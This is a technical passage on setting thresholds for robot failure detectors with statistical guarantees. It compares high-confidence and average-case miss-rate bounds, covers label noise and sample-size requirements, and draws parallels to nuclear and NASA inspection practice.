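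Each limit on the plot holds with 95% confidence by itself, but the confidence that they all hold is lower. Suppose the engineer looks at ranks 1, 2 and 3, with limits of 4.9%, 7.7% and 10.1%, and picks whichever looks best. The chance that at least one of the three limits is too low is about 9.5%, nearly twice the tolerated 5%. Dividing δ by three gives at least 95% confidence that all three hold, but raises them to 6.6%, 9.7% and 12.3%.

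A limit that holds for every possible threshold at once is much looser. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) mentions the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality as one option. This inequality adds the same margin to the observed miss rate at every threshold. With 60 failures and 95% confidence, the margin is 15.8 percentage points, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold. The easiest solution is to agree on α before anyone sees the scores.

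### Certifying false alarms as well

The umbrella algorithm does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. An engineer who needs limits on both misses and false alarms can use the more general procedure in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). It starts from a list of candidate settings, such as 100 possible thresholds, and treats each as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

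For each candidate, the engineer calculates a p-value, the probability that a detector with a miss rate of exactly α would do at least as well on the sample as this one did. For misses, this is the binomial probability from the previous section. With a 10% target, one miss in 60 gives a p-value of 1.4%, and two misses give 5.3%. For losses that are not simply yes or no, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a looser formula, the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which gives 3.2% for one miss in 60.

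With many candidate thresholds, some will pass by luck, so the procedure needs a correction. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of 100 thresholds needs a p-value of at most 0.05%. Even a threshold that misses none of the 60 failures has a p-value of 0.18%, so the engineer could certify none of them. With 60 failures and this correction, the engineer can certify a 10% miss rate only if there are 27 candidates or fewer.

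Fixed sequence testing avoids this. The engineer orders the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. If the order runs from low to high, a threshold passes when the detector misses at most one of the 60 failures. On a fine enough grid, the highest passing threshold is the second-lowest failure score. Learn then Test therefore gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm when only the miss rate is being controlled.

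To limit both errors, the engineer takes the larger of the two p-values for each candidate. If a threshold violates either limit, the p-value for that error is rarely small, so the larger one is rarely small either. Suppose the engineer also has 60 calibration successes and wants a false alarm rate of at most 20%. A threshold passes if it misses at most one failure and causes at most six false alarms, where six false alarms give a p-value of 3.1%. However, the thresholds no longer have a natural testing order. The lowest fail on false alarms and the highest on misses, so testing from either end would stop immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using separate data to find a promising order, but with only 60 failures it is hard to set any aside.

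With only one threshold to set, a simpler method works. With probability at least 98.6%, every threshold at or below the second-lowest failure score has a miss rate of at most 10%. With probability at least 96.9%, every threshold above the seventh-highest success score has a false alarm rate of at most 20%. The chances of these two statements being wrong add up to at most 4.5%, so any threshold in both ranges meets both limits with at least 95% confidence. Such a threshold may not exist. If failure and success scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their means must be about three standard deviations apart before one usually exists. Podolinsky and colleagues also found no threshold in several of their runs, because the data couldn't support both limits.

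Learn then Test is more useful when there are several settings to choose together, such as a threshold and the number of seconds the score must stay above it. But Angelopoulos and colleagues used about 4,000 to 8,000 calibration examples in their experiments. They also found that limits holding for all settings at once performed poorly, because this is a stricter requirement than necessary.

A newer option is to let the detector abstain. Rava and Gang use two thresholds. The detector raises an alarm for rollouts that score above the upper threshold, passes those below the lower one, and leaves the rest undecided, for example so that a person can review them. Their method limits both error rates at once, counting only the failures and successes on which the detector decides, while leaving as few rollouts undecided as it can.

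Rava and Gang's method can search all pairs of thresholds without correcting for the number of pairs. For each class, they show that a single sequence of random draws bounds the results of every unsafe pair, then calculate the exact probability that this sequence ever reaches the passing mark. In one simulation with 100 calibration examples per class and 10% limits on both errors, their method left 20% of cases undecided, against 78% for Learn then Test with fixed sequence testing. In an easier simulation with 500 examples per class, both methods left about 42% undecided. Neither method broke its limits in more than 0.7% of repetitions, although 5% was allowed, so both are more cautious than necessary. In this setting, a robot failure detector could meet a 10% limit on its miss rate even if it left most failures undecided.

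Failures also differ in severity, and an engineer may want a stricter limit on the miss rate for collisions than for dropped markers. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, sets a separate high-probability limit for each severity level, so that severe cases rarely end up in a milder class. Each limit needs its own calibration failures. If only ten of the engineer's 60 failures are collisions, the lowest miss rate the engineer can certify for collisions is 25.9% at 95% confidence.

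### When some labels are wrong

If some of the 60 labeled failures were really successes, the guarantee usually still holds, but false alarms increase. Successes tend to have low scores, so the mislabeled ones fall near the bottom of the sorted list and lower the threshold.

Suppose 5% of the labeled failures are mislabeled successes, and 70% of successes raise no alarm at some threshold. If the detector's true miss rate is 6.8%, its miss rate on the labeled failures is 0.95 × 6.8% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 10%. A threshold that just meets a 10% target on these labels therefore has a true miss rate of 6.8%, and the detector raises more false alarms than it would at a true miss rate of 10%.

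Yao and colleagues give an example with more label errors, in which 15% of the labels in each class are wrong and the means of the two score distributions are two standard deviations apart. A threshold that gives a 5% rate of the more serious error on the labeled data has a true rate of 0.6%. The rate of the other error is about 70%, compared with about 36% if the labels were correct.

Their adjusted algorithm estimates how much the wrong labels inflate the measured error rate and raises the threshold accordingly. It requires the fraction of labels that are wrong, or a lower bound on it. If an engineer thinks that between 3% and 8% of the failure labels are wrong, the safe input is 3%. In their simulations, estimates that were right on average broke the guarantee, because about half of them were too high and raised the threshold too far.

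For a small set of failures, the adjustment may not help enough to justify using some of them to estimate the correction. If the engineer used 30 of the 60 for that, the other 30 would allow only rank 1. Rechecking the videos of the five lowest-scoring failures would probably help more, as long as the engineer disregards what the detector did and corrects only clear mistakes. Even then, dropping failures from the bottom of the list raises the threshold, so it is better to recheck all 60.

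The reverse mistake is labeling a failure as a success. If this happens at random, it only shrinks the set of calibration failures. But people are more likely to overlook subtle failures, such as a lid that sits slightly loose on the pot, and a detector may well give these low scores too. The 60 labeled failures would then be easier to catch than failures in general, and the true miss rate could exceed 10% without any sign of it. Yao and colleagues' analysis assumes that, within each true class, wrong labels are equally likely for easy and hard cases, so their method does not protect against this.

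With more than two classes, ignoring wrong labels is no longer reliably safe. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) finds that it makes the error control too strict in some simulations and too loose in others. This matters for an engineer who sets separate limits for several kinds of failure and sometimes mislabels one kind as another.

### Assuming a distribution for the scores

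The umbrella algorithm can't certify anything with too few failures, because even the lowest score may lie above q. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have the rarer type, mesothelioma. Certifying a 5% miss rate for mesothelioma at 95% confidence takes 59 mesothelioma cases for calibration, nearly twice the 31 in the whole data set.

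Their alternative assumes that the measurements in each class follow a normal distribution and that both classes have the same spread. The score is a weighted sum of the measurements, so it is normally distributed as well, and the miss rate at any threshold depends only on the average failure score and the spread. For a robot, the rule becomes

threshold = (average failure score) − t × S/√n − 1.28 × (upper limit on the spread).

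Here S is the standard deviation of the n calibration scores, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.8 for ten failures at 95% confidence. The term with t allows for the chance that the sample average is too high. The number 1.28 appears because 10% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its average. Successes have the same spread as failures and are plentiful, so most of the information about the spread can come from them, and the few failures are needed only to estimate the average.

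The parametric method can need far fewer failures than the umbrella algorithm. In the earlier example, the averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. If the successes determine the spread exactly, a typical parametric threshold set from 10 failures has a false alarm rate of about 44%, which the umbrella algorithm needs 60 failures to match. With 60 failures, the parametric rate falls to about 31%. Real thresholds would be lower, and so raise more false alarms, because Tong, Xia and colleagues use a generous limit on the spread. Their guarantee also requires a minimum training set size, and nobody can check whether a given set meets it, although their simulations suggest that moderate sizes are enough.

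If the scores don't follow the assumed distribution, the limit can be wrong, and more data won't fix it. Suppose 85% of the arm's failures have normally distributed scores, and the other 15% are missed grasps whose scores are five standard deviations lower. With many failures, the threshold ends up about two standard deviations below the main group's average. The detector then catches almost none of the missed grasps, and its true miss rate is about 17%, above the calculated limit of 10%. The umbrella algorithm handles these failures correctly. About nine of the 60 calibration failures would be missed grasps, so the second-lowest score, which it uses as the threshold, would come from one of them.

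An engineer with 60 failures would notice nine scores far below the rest and drop the normality assumption. With ten failures, there is a 20% chance that none of them is a missed grasp, and nothing in the data would then look wrong. The parametric method is most attractive for small samples, where a false assumption is also hardest to detect. Robot failure scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, because they come from several failure modes and each score is the highest reading of a whole rollout.

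## Conformal calibration on failures: a guarantee on average

With 60 labeled failures and a 10% target, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold at the second-lowest failure score. Conformal calibration sets it at the sixth-lowest, which lowers the false alarm rate, from about 44% to about 24% in the earlier example where the average scores of failures and successes lie two standard deviations apart. But the 10% limit on the miss rate then holds only on average, not with high confidence.

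### The rank of the next failure

Conformal prediction, which Rao and colleagues use to limit false alarms, works just as well on failures. Suppose the engineer has scored 60 failures and the arm then fails once more. If the new failure is exchangeable with the 60 and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 61. With the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 60 scores, the detector misses the new failure exactly when the new score is one of the six lowest of all 61, which has probability 6/61, or 9.8%.

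For n failures and a threshold at rank k, the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1). The highest rank that meets a target α is therefore α(n + 1), rounded down. If scores can tie, the probability is at most k/(n + 1).

Unlike the umbrella algorithm's proof, the rank argument does not need the failures to be independent. However, the 9.8% combines the randomness in which 60 failures the engineer happened to collect with the randomness in which failure comes next, while the umbrella algorithm keeps the two separate.

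The lowest miss rate an engineer can guarantee this way with n labeled failures is 1/(n + 1), by setting the threshold at the lowest failure score. That is 1.6% with 60 failures and 9.1% with ten.

### An algorithm for warning systems

Luo and colleagues turn the rank argument into an algorithm. In their main example, a driving assistant predicts where the surrounding cars will be and computes the distance to the nearest one. A situation counts as dangerous if, without a warning, the real distance would fall below a set limit. The predicted distance is the score, so low scores are suspicious here, whereas high scores are suspicious for the Panda arm's detector.

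The algorithm starts from n recorded dangerous situations and a setting ε, which is close to the target miss rate. For each new prediction, it does the following:

1. Count the recorded dangerous situations whose predicted distance was smaller than the new one.
2. Add one. If some recorded distances equal the new one, also add a random whole number between zero and the number of ties.
3. Divide by n + 1 to get a fraction q.
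4. Issue a warning if q is at most 1 − ε.

For example, if the new distance is larger than 57 of the 60 recorded ones, the new situation looks safer than almost all the dangerous ones on record, and q is 58/61, or 95.1%. With ε at 8.4%, the system warns only when q is at most 91.6%, so it stays silent.

Their Proposition 1 states that the probability of missing a dangerous situation is at most ε + 1/(n + 1), if that situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones. In the proof, the count from step 1 plus the random number from step 2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for rounding, and Luo and colleagues subtract it from the target to get ε. For a 10% target and 60 failures, ε is 8.4%. The system then misses a dangerous situation only if that situation ranks among the six safest-looking of 61, which has the same 9.8% probability as before. Without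 the subtraction, the system would miss any situation in the seven safest-looking ranks, and the probability would be 11.5%.

The allowance can be slightly too large. With 19 failures and a 5% target, it leaves ε at zero, so the system warns every time, even though, by the simple rank argument, a threshold at the most extreme of the 19 scores meets the target. The discrepancy disappears with a 20th failure.

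For a target miss rate α below 1/(n + 1), Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. With ten failures and a 5% target, this minimum is 45%. A system could meet the target by sounding the alarm at random 45% of the time and otherwise using the lowest failure score as its threshold.

Proposition 1 covers one new situation at a time, but a robot's detector checks its score repeatedly during a rollout, and each check is another chance for error. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which studies when a robot should switch to a backup controller, adapts the algorithm for this reason. The engineer with the Panda arm avoids the problem by keeping only the highest score of each rollout.

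### Using the same failures to learn the score and set the threshold

If the score itself has to be learned from failures, the engineer normally splits them, for example into 30 for training and 30 for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) presents a method that avoids the split. A person watches a robot, such as a small drone, and stops each rollout as soon as it looks unsafe. The robot's state at that moment (for the drone, its position, orientation and velocity) is recorded as an error state. The detector raises an alarm if the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest error state is at most r, so a smaller distance corresponds to a higher score.

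To choose r from 60 error states, the engineer measures the distance from each state to its nearest neighbor among the other 59, leaving out the state itself because that distance is always zero. The threshold r is the k-th smallest of these 60 distances, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a 10% target, k is 55.

Their Theorem V.1 states that if the error states are independent draws from the same distribution, a new one lies farther than r from all the recorded ones with probability at most α. To see why, suppose we add the new error state to the 60 recorded ones and measure each state's distance to its nearest neighbor among the other 60. These 61 distances are exchangeable, so the new state's distance is among the six largest with probability 6/61. The engineer measured the 60 old distances without the new state. Including it can only shorten them, so the engineer's r is at least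 as large as it would be with the new state included, and a larger r can only cause more alarms.

The theorem also saves computation. The general method, full conformal prediction, would recompute the scores of all recorded failures for every new state, but here the engineer computes r once, in advance. The resulting detector is only slightly more cautious than necessary. In the 60-failure example, its average miss rate is between 8.2% and 9.8% if no distances tie.

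Distance to past failures alone may not separate dangerous states from safe ones. Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. The theorem still holds because the safe states stay fixed while the failures vary. It also holds if the engineer compresses camera images into fewer numbers before measuring distances, as long as nobody used the error states to design the compression.

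The smallest miss rate the method can enforce is again 1/(n + 1). With all 25 failures used for calibration, that is 3.8%. If 15 of them are used to train the detector and only the other ten to calibrate it, the minimum rises to 9.1%.

### From single states to whole rollouts

Theorem V.1 covers a single error state, but the detector checks every state of a rollout, and neighboring states are far from independent. Feldman and colleagues address this by using the fact that every unsafe rollout in their data ends at its error state. If the detector misses a rollout, it raised no alarm at any state, including the last one. The probability of missing the rollout is therefore no greater than the probability of raising no alarm at the last state, which is at most α. This argument needs no assumptions about the earlier states, because an alarm there can only make a miss less likely.

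An alarm that comes only at the error state satisfies this guarantee, but it may be too late. To get earlier alarms, the labeler can stop rollouts early or mark a state several time steps before the failure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) take the second approach for test pilots in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. They simulate flights until 50 become unsafe and record what the instruments showed 0.25 seconds before each failure. Calibrating on those readings limits the share of failures that have no alarm at least 0.25 seconds beforehand. The pilot also sees a continuous risk measure, the smallest target miss rate at which the detector would stay silent, and can abort the maneuver when it rises.

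The engineer can multiply the miss rate by the policy's failure rate to get the share of all rollouts that end in a missed failure. If the arm fails in 20% of rollouts and the detector misses at most 10% of those failures, at most 2% of rollouts end in a missed failure. To lower that to 1%, the engineer would set the target miss rate to 5%. The failure rate is an estimate, so Feldman and colleagues suggest that a cautious user replace it with an upper limit.

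### How far one calibration set can stray from the average

With 19 failures and the threshold at the lowest score, the average miss rate is 1/20, or 5%. The true miss rate exceeds p only if all 19 calibration scores lie above the p-quantile of future failure scores, which happens with probability (1 − p)^19. So the true rate exceeds 5% in about 38% of calibration draws and 10% in about 13.5%. Half of all draws give a rate below 3.6%, which offsets the higher rates in the average.

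The table shows what an engineer can conclude about the same threshold under each guarantee. The limits in the fourth column hold with 95% confidence.

| Failures | Rank of threshold | Average miss rate | Limit on true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 60 | 6 | 9.8% | 16.7% | 43.7% |

Most engineers whose rank 6 threshold gives a true miss rate above the 10% target exceed it by a few points, but about one in ten of all engineers who use rank 6 gets a true miss rate above 15%.

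Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, found the same spread in images of colon tissue. Their classifier outputs a set of possible tissue types, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave a classifier that was right less than 85% of the time, close to the 0.85^10, or about 20%, that theory predicts. They argue that the average guarantee assumes a new calibration set for each round of use, whereas a hospital calibrates once and uses the result on many patients.

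More failures reduce the spread only slowly. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that even with 100 calibration examples and a 10% target, nearly half of calibration sets give an error rate above the target, and about one in ten give a rate above 14%. They recommend a stricter rank that keeps the error rate below a limit with a stated confidence. For a failure detector, their rule gives the same rank as the umbrella algorithm.

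This conversion is possible because the miss rate at a given rank follows a known beta distribution when the calibration failures are independent and were not used in training. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that thresholds set on held-out data automatically have a high-confidence guarantee, though with a looser limit than the average one. Some robotics researchers already use a corrected threshold. For example, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which calibrates when a robot planner should ask a person, uses 400 examples and a tolerated risk of 1% so that the threshold can be reused without recalibrating.

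The conversion does not work for the nearest-neighbor method. Two error states that are each other's nearest neighbors have the same distance, so the 60 distances are not independent and the binomial formula does not apply. Bian and Barber (2022) prove in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that full conformal prediction has no general high-confidence guarantee. They construct learning rules that satisfy the average guarantee but are almost always wrong for a fraction of about α of the training sets and almost always right for the rest.

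Those rules are artificial, and for a 10% target the theorem is only informative above roughly 38,000 examples. It does not show that a nearest-neighbor detector with 60 failures performs badly, and Feldman and colleagues saw miss rates fairly close to the target in simulation. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that a high-confidence limit is possible without held-out failures for learning rules whose predictions barely change when one example changes. But an engineer who wants such a limit without further assumptions still has to hold out some failures.

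### Who can rely on the average

Luo and colleagues defend the average guarantee because it needs fewer failures, needs weaker assumptions, and suits people who rarely face a failure. It does need fewer failures, but the exact binomial bound gave a factor of only about three for a 5% target.

They assume that each new failure, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration failures. They give the example of driving data in which each calibration snippet comes from a different scene, while the later snippets all come from one new scene and resemble each other. Each later snippet is still exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee holds for each one, but the misses may cluster.

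But the high-confidence guarantee also holds in that example. The umbrella algorithm's proof requires the calibration failures to be independent and the later failures to come from the same pool, but the later failures can depend on each other. The weaker assumption matters when the calibration failures are dependent, as in the earlier example of 61 shuffled failures. There the rank argument gives the exact probability of missing the last failure, and the binomial formula does not apply.

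Luo and colleagues also note that their guarantee always holds, whereas a high-confidence guarantee can fail with probability δ. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because unlucky calibration sets occur under both guarantees. The average guarantee includes their high miss rates in the average instead of counting them separately.

Their best argument is that an individual driver loses nothing by relying on the average. The driver will probably face at most one collision, and for a single event, an unknown miss rate that averages 5% gives the same probability of a miss as a rate of exactly 5%.

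In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) calibrate many conformal failure predictors on different data sets, using a small artificial example with a 5% target miss rate. The average miss rate meets the target, but many individual predictors exceed it. A designer with a single data set gets one of these predictors and cannot tell whether it exceeds the target. Farid and colleagues conclude that the designer needs a guarantee that holds with high probability over the data set.

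They are right about the designer, and the difference appears when one threshold is used on many failures. Suppose a company calibrates on 19 failures, uses the lowest score as the threshold on all its robots, and the robots then fail 100 times. It should expect five misses. If the true miss rate were known to be 5%, the chance of more than ten misses would be about 1%. With the calibrated threshold it is about 13%, because a threshold that happens to be too high raises the miss rate on every robot. Luo and colleagues concede that their guarantee may reassure a fleet operator less than a driver, but they attribute this to correlation between the situations the cars encounter. The shared threshold causes the problem even if all 100 failures are independent.

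However, Farid and colleagues overstate the difficulty of fixing this within conformal prediction when they call it non-trivial to reduce the fraction of bad predictors. When the threshold comes from held-back failures, the engineer only has to choose a lower rank, as the umbrella algorithm does. Farid and colleagues' own method, which learns the predictor and bounds its errors together, used 20,000 simulated environments for a drone, far more than a team with a few dozen real failures could collect.

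The engineer with one Panda arm is in the designer's position, because the same threshold will apply to that arm's future failures. Rank 2 is the right choice if the 10% limit has to hold for that arm. If 44% false alarms would make the detector unusable, the engineer can use rank 6 and report both the 9.8% average and the 16.7% limit. A customer who saw only the 9.8% could mistake it for a limit on that arm's miss rate.

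## How many failures a guarantee needs

At 95% confidence, certifying a 10% miss rate takes at least 29 calibration failures, and certifying 5% takes at least 59. With only that many failures, the threshold must be set at the lowest failure score, which causes far more false alarms than a threshold based on several hundred failures would.

### From a target to a count

The lowest calibration score is the most cautious threshold that the umbrella algorithm can choose. As the previous section showed, its true miss rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)^n, which must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

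n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 10% target and a 5% tolerated risk, the right-hand side is −3.00 / −0.105 ≈ 28.4, so the engineer needs 29 failures. Tong and colleagues state the same formula but swap the results of two worked examples. The correct minimum is 29 for a 10% target at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% target at 90% confidence.

With more failures, the engineer can allow some misses. The table gives the smallest n at which the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is at or below the target. The last column gives the minimum n for the average guarantee, 1/α − 1.

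| Target miss rate | 0 misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses | Average guarantee, 0 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 | 4 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 99 |

Halving a small target miss rate roughly doubles the number of labeled failures needed. If the detector misses none of them, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the minimum by only about half, to 44 failures for a 10% target and 90 for a 5% target.

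If the engineer fixed the threshold beforehand, a test that allows no misses is a poor plan, because a good detector can easily miss one failure. Suppose the true miss rate is 1% and the target is 5%. The detector would catch all 59 failures in a 59-failure test only 55% of the time. It would pass a test with 124 failures and two allowed misses 87% of the time, and one with 153 failures and three allowed misses 93% of the time. The engineer has to choose the test size in advance, for the reasons given earlier against stopping when the count looks good.

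A threshold taken from the failures always passes such a test, because its rank among them fixes the number of misses. A small sample leads to more false alarms instead.

### Below the minimum

Suppose the engineer has only 20 failures and still wants a 10% limit at 95% confidence. Setting the threshold at the lowest failure score leaves a 12% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%, more than the 5% allowed. Setting it somewhat below the lowest score doesn't guarantee the limit either, unless the engineer knows something about how failure scores are distributed.

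Suppose that slightly more than 10% of the arm's failures all receive one particular score, which is also common among successes. There is a 12% chance that none of these failures is among the 20 labeled ones, in which case the engineer's data would look the same as if such failures didn't exist. If the detector then stays silent at that score, it misses all of them, so its miss rate exceeds 10%, and this would happen more often than the tolerated 5%. The same argument works for every possible score, so the only detector that is safe for all kinds of failures is one that always sounds the alarm.

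An engineer in this position can loosen the target to 13.9%, accept a 12% risk, switch to the average guarantee, or assume a distribution for the scores, as the parametric method does.

The average guarantee also needs a minimum number of failures. With n < 1/α − 1 failures, the lower bound of Luo and colleagues from the previous section implies that any rule based on the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α.

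The proof uses the fact that a new failure is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among the recorded scores. A rule that raises no alarm in even one position therefore misses at least one failure in n + 1. With 60 failures that is 1.6%, above the 1% target. The rule can then reach 1% only by sounding the alarm at random, regardless of the score, in at least 39% of cases. These random alarms occur as often on successes as on failures, so the false alarm rate is at least 39% even if the score separates the two perfectly. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for all rules, including those that use the actual values of the scores.

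### What a small sample costs in false alarms

Suppose the scores of successes are normally distributed with mean 0, the scores of failures are normally distributed with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target miss rate is 5%. If the engineer knew these distributions, the best threshold would be 1.36. Flagging scores above it would miss 5% of failures and falsely flag 9% of successes.

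The next table shows the umbrella algorithm's results at 95% confidence without that knowledge. The last two columns give median rates over all possible calibration sets.

| Calibration failures | Rank of threshold | Median true miss rate | Median false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 92 | 1 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 93 | 2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 124 | 3 | 2.1% | 16% |
| 153 | 4 | 2.4% | 15% |
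| 500 | 17 | 3.3% | 12% |

With 59 failures, the median miss rate is less than a quarter of what the target allows. The threshold has to be this strict because the lowest of 59 scores varies a lot from one set of failures to the next. The false alarm rate is above 47% for one set in ten and below 11% for another one in ten. With 500 failures, that range narrows to about 10% to 15%.

Calibrating on more failures can raise the false alarm rate. From 59 to 92 failures, the threshold stays at the lowest score, which tends to fall as failures are added. False alarms therefore rise from 23% to 29%, then drop to 18% at 93 failures, when rank 2 becomes available. An engineer with 92 failures would do better to calibrate on 59 of them, chosen at random, and train on the other 33. The engineer with 60 failures and a 10% target is in a similar position, since rank 2 is available from 46 failures onward.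 In the earlier example with means two standard deviations apart, calibrating on 46 failures instead of 60 would lower the false alarm rate from about 44% to about 39%.

This also casts doubt on Luo and colleagues' suggestion to collect 1.5/α − 1 failures, about 30 for a 5% target, to keep false alarms low under the average guarantee. By the simple rank argument, the threshold is at the lowest score with both 19 and 29 failures, so the extra ten make false alarms more likely, and the first improvement comes with the 39th failure.

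Nuclear engineers face the same sample-size requirement when they show that a reactor stays within its limits in an accident. They run a computer model many times with varied inputs and take the highest result as a bound, using a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. The highest of 59 runs exceeds at least 95% of possible results with 95% confidence. The abstract of *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

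Hallee and Metzroth (2017) calculated how far the method overshoots for normally distributed results. The true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the estimate from 59 runs lies 2.313 above it, which is 41% too far. With 93 runs and the second-highest result, the overshoot falls to 29%. Reactor engineers can reduce it further with more computer time, which is much easier to get than more robot failures.

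A better score also reduces false alarms. If the means in the example were 4 apart instead of 3, 59 failures would typically give 4% false alarms instead of 23%. A looser target helps too. Luo and colleagues tested their method on simulated grasps, using a neural network's predicted probability of success as the score. A 10% target gave 4% false alarms, and a 5% target gave 11%.

### The 29-flaw test in materials inspection

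NASA has long used the count of 29 to qualify the people and instruments that look for cracks in spacecraft parts. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) explains that NASA requires a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence for metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crew. One accepted way to show this is to test at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of the same size. Generazio's *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* traces the 29-out-of-29 test to work from 1976 and 1982. It also works through the test that allows two misses for a 10% target miss rate, which requires finding 59 of 61 flaws.

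The test is hard to pass. An inspector who finds 95% of such flaws has half the allowed miss rate, but will find all 29 only 23% of the time. Each inspector must also qualify separately, even if colleagues use the same instrument.

NASA engineers also have to deal with false alarms. Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls everything a flaw detects every flaw. Generazio warns that an inspection may meet the 90% detection requirement but with more false alarms. NASA's standard requires an estimate of the false alarm rate but sets no maximum, and the guidebook uses 1% in its examples.

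Even 29 specimens can be hard to make, so the guidebook offers a method for as few as ten, which assumes normally distributed signals. This method shares the weakness described earlier for the parametric method. Koshti and colleagues concede that the assumption is harder to check with few flaws, and they ask engineers to support it with the physics of the instrument and larger data sets from similar flaws. Robot engineers rarely have either kind of support for a detector's score.

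Larger cracks are usually easier to detect, so a test at one size can support a claim about all larger cracks, once engineers have checked that detection improves with size. Robot failures have no such order, so catching 29 out of 29 dropped markers does not support any claim about a badly folded cloth.

### Dividing failures between training and calibration

Tong, Xia and colleagues note that the minimum counts apply only to calibration failures. An engineer with 100 failures and a 10% target could calibrate on 29, 46, 61 or 76 of them and train on the rest. Any number in between wastes some failures. For example, the usual half-and-half split calibrates on 50, which puts the threshold at rank 2, the same as 46 would.

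The best split depends on how much the score improves with more training failures. Tong, Xia and colleagues propose testing nine splits, from 10% to 90% for training. For each split, they train and calibrate the classifier several times, each time holding out a different part of the plentiful class and measuring the classifier's errors on it. They keep the split with the fewest errors, which for a robot means the fewest false alarms on held-out successes.

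This choice can weaken the guarantee. A split may have few false alarms only because its calibration failures happened to score high, which raises the threshold and causes more missed failures. Tong, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the selection for every new data set would break the guarantee, but argue that it holds if the engineer selects the proportion once and keeps it for all later data sets. An engineer with a single set of failures would select the proportion and set the threshold on the same failures, so the argument doesn't cover that threshold. Dividing δ by nine would restore the guarantee but raise the minimum number of failures for a 10% target from 29 to 50. Choosing the split using failures from an earlier detector or a simulator avoids this increase.

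Detectors that learn only from successes, such as FIPER, avoid the problem because they leave all the failures for calibration. The nearest-neighbor method of Feldman and colleagues also avoids it, if the average guarantee is enough.

### A guarantee for each task or failure mode

A detector can meet a limit on its overall miss rate and still be useless on one task. With 30 failures for each of the 13 tasks in *SAFE*, a detector that missed every failure on one task and caught all the others would have an overall miss rate of only 7.7%.

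With 30 failures per task, the engineer can set each task's threshold at its lowest failure score and certify a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Each task's miss rate has a 4.2% chance of exceeding 10%, and the chance that at least one of the 13 does is 43%. To have 95% confidence that all 13 limits hold, the engineer has to divide the 5% error probability δ by 13. This raises the minimum to 53 failures per task, or 689 in total, compared with 29 for a single overall guarantee.

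Guaranteeing a separate miss rate for each failure mode takes even more failures, because nobody can choose which mode occurs next. If 15% of the arm's failures are missed grasps, collecting 29 missed grasps takes about 190 failures. The engineer can reduce the number needed by grouping similar tasks or modes, or by setting a separate limit only for those that could injure someone, but has to choose the groups before seeing the calibration scores.

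### Robot time

The number of rollouts needed is roughly the number of failures divided by the failure rate. For a policy that fails in 5% of attempts, 59 failures take about 1,180 rollouts, which is 20 hours at one attempt a minute. The number varies by chance, so a 95% chance of getting 59 failures requires about 1,440 rollouts. Certifying a 1% miss rate takes 299 failures, which is about 6,000 rollouts or 100 hours.

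At a 1% failure rate, collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 rollouts. Feldman and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation, where they do no damage, but the guarantee then covers only failures like the simulated ones.

### Choosing the target from an overall limit

The share of rollouts that end in an unannounced failure is the failure rate times the miss rate, so a limit on that share sets the target miss rate. If the policy fails in 5% of rollouts and at most 1% of rollouts may end in an unannounced failure, the miss rate can be as high as 20%, and certifying that takes at least 14 labeled failures.

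If the failure rate is estimated from 10 failures in 200 rollouts, its exact upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 9.0%, so the miss rate must be at most 1/9, or 11.1%. Certifying that miss rate at 97.5% confidence as well keeps the total risk of error at 5% and takes at least 32 failures.

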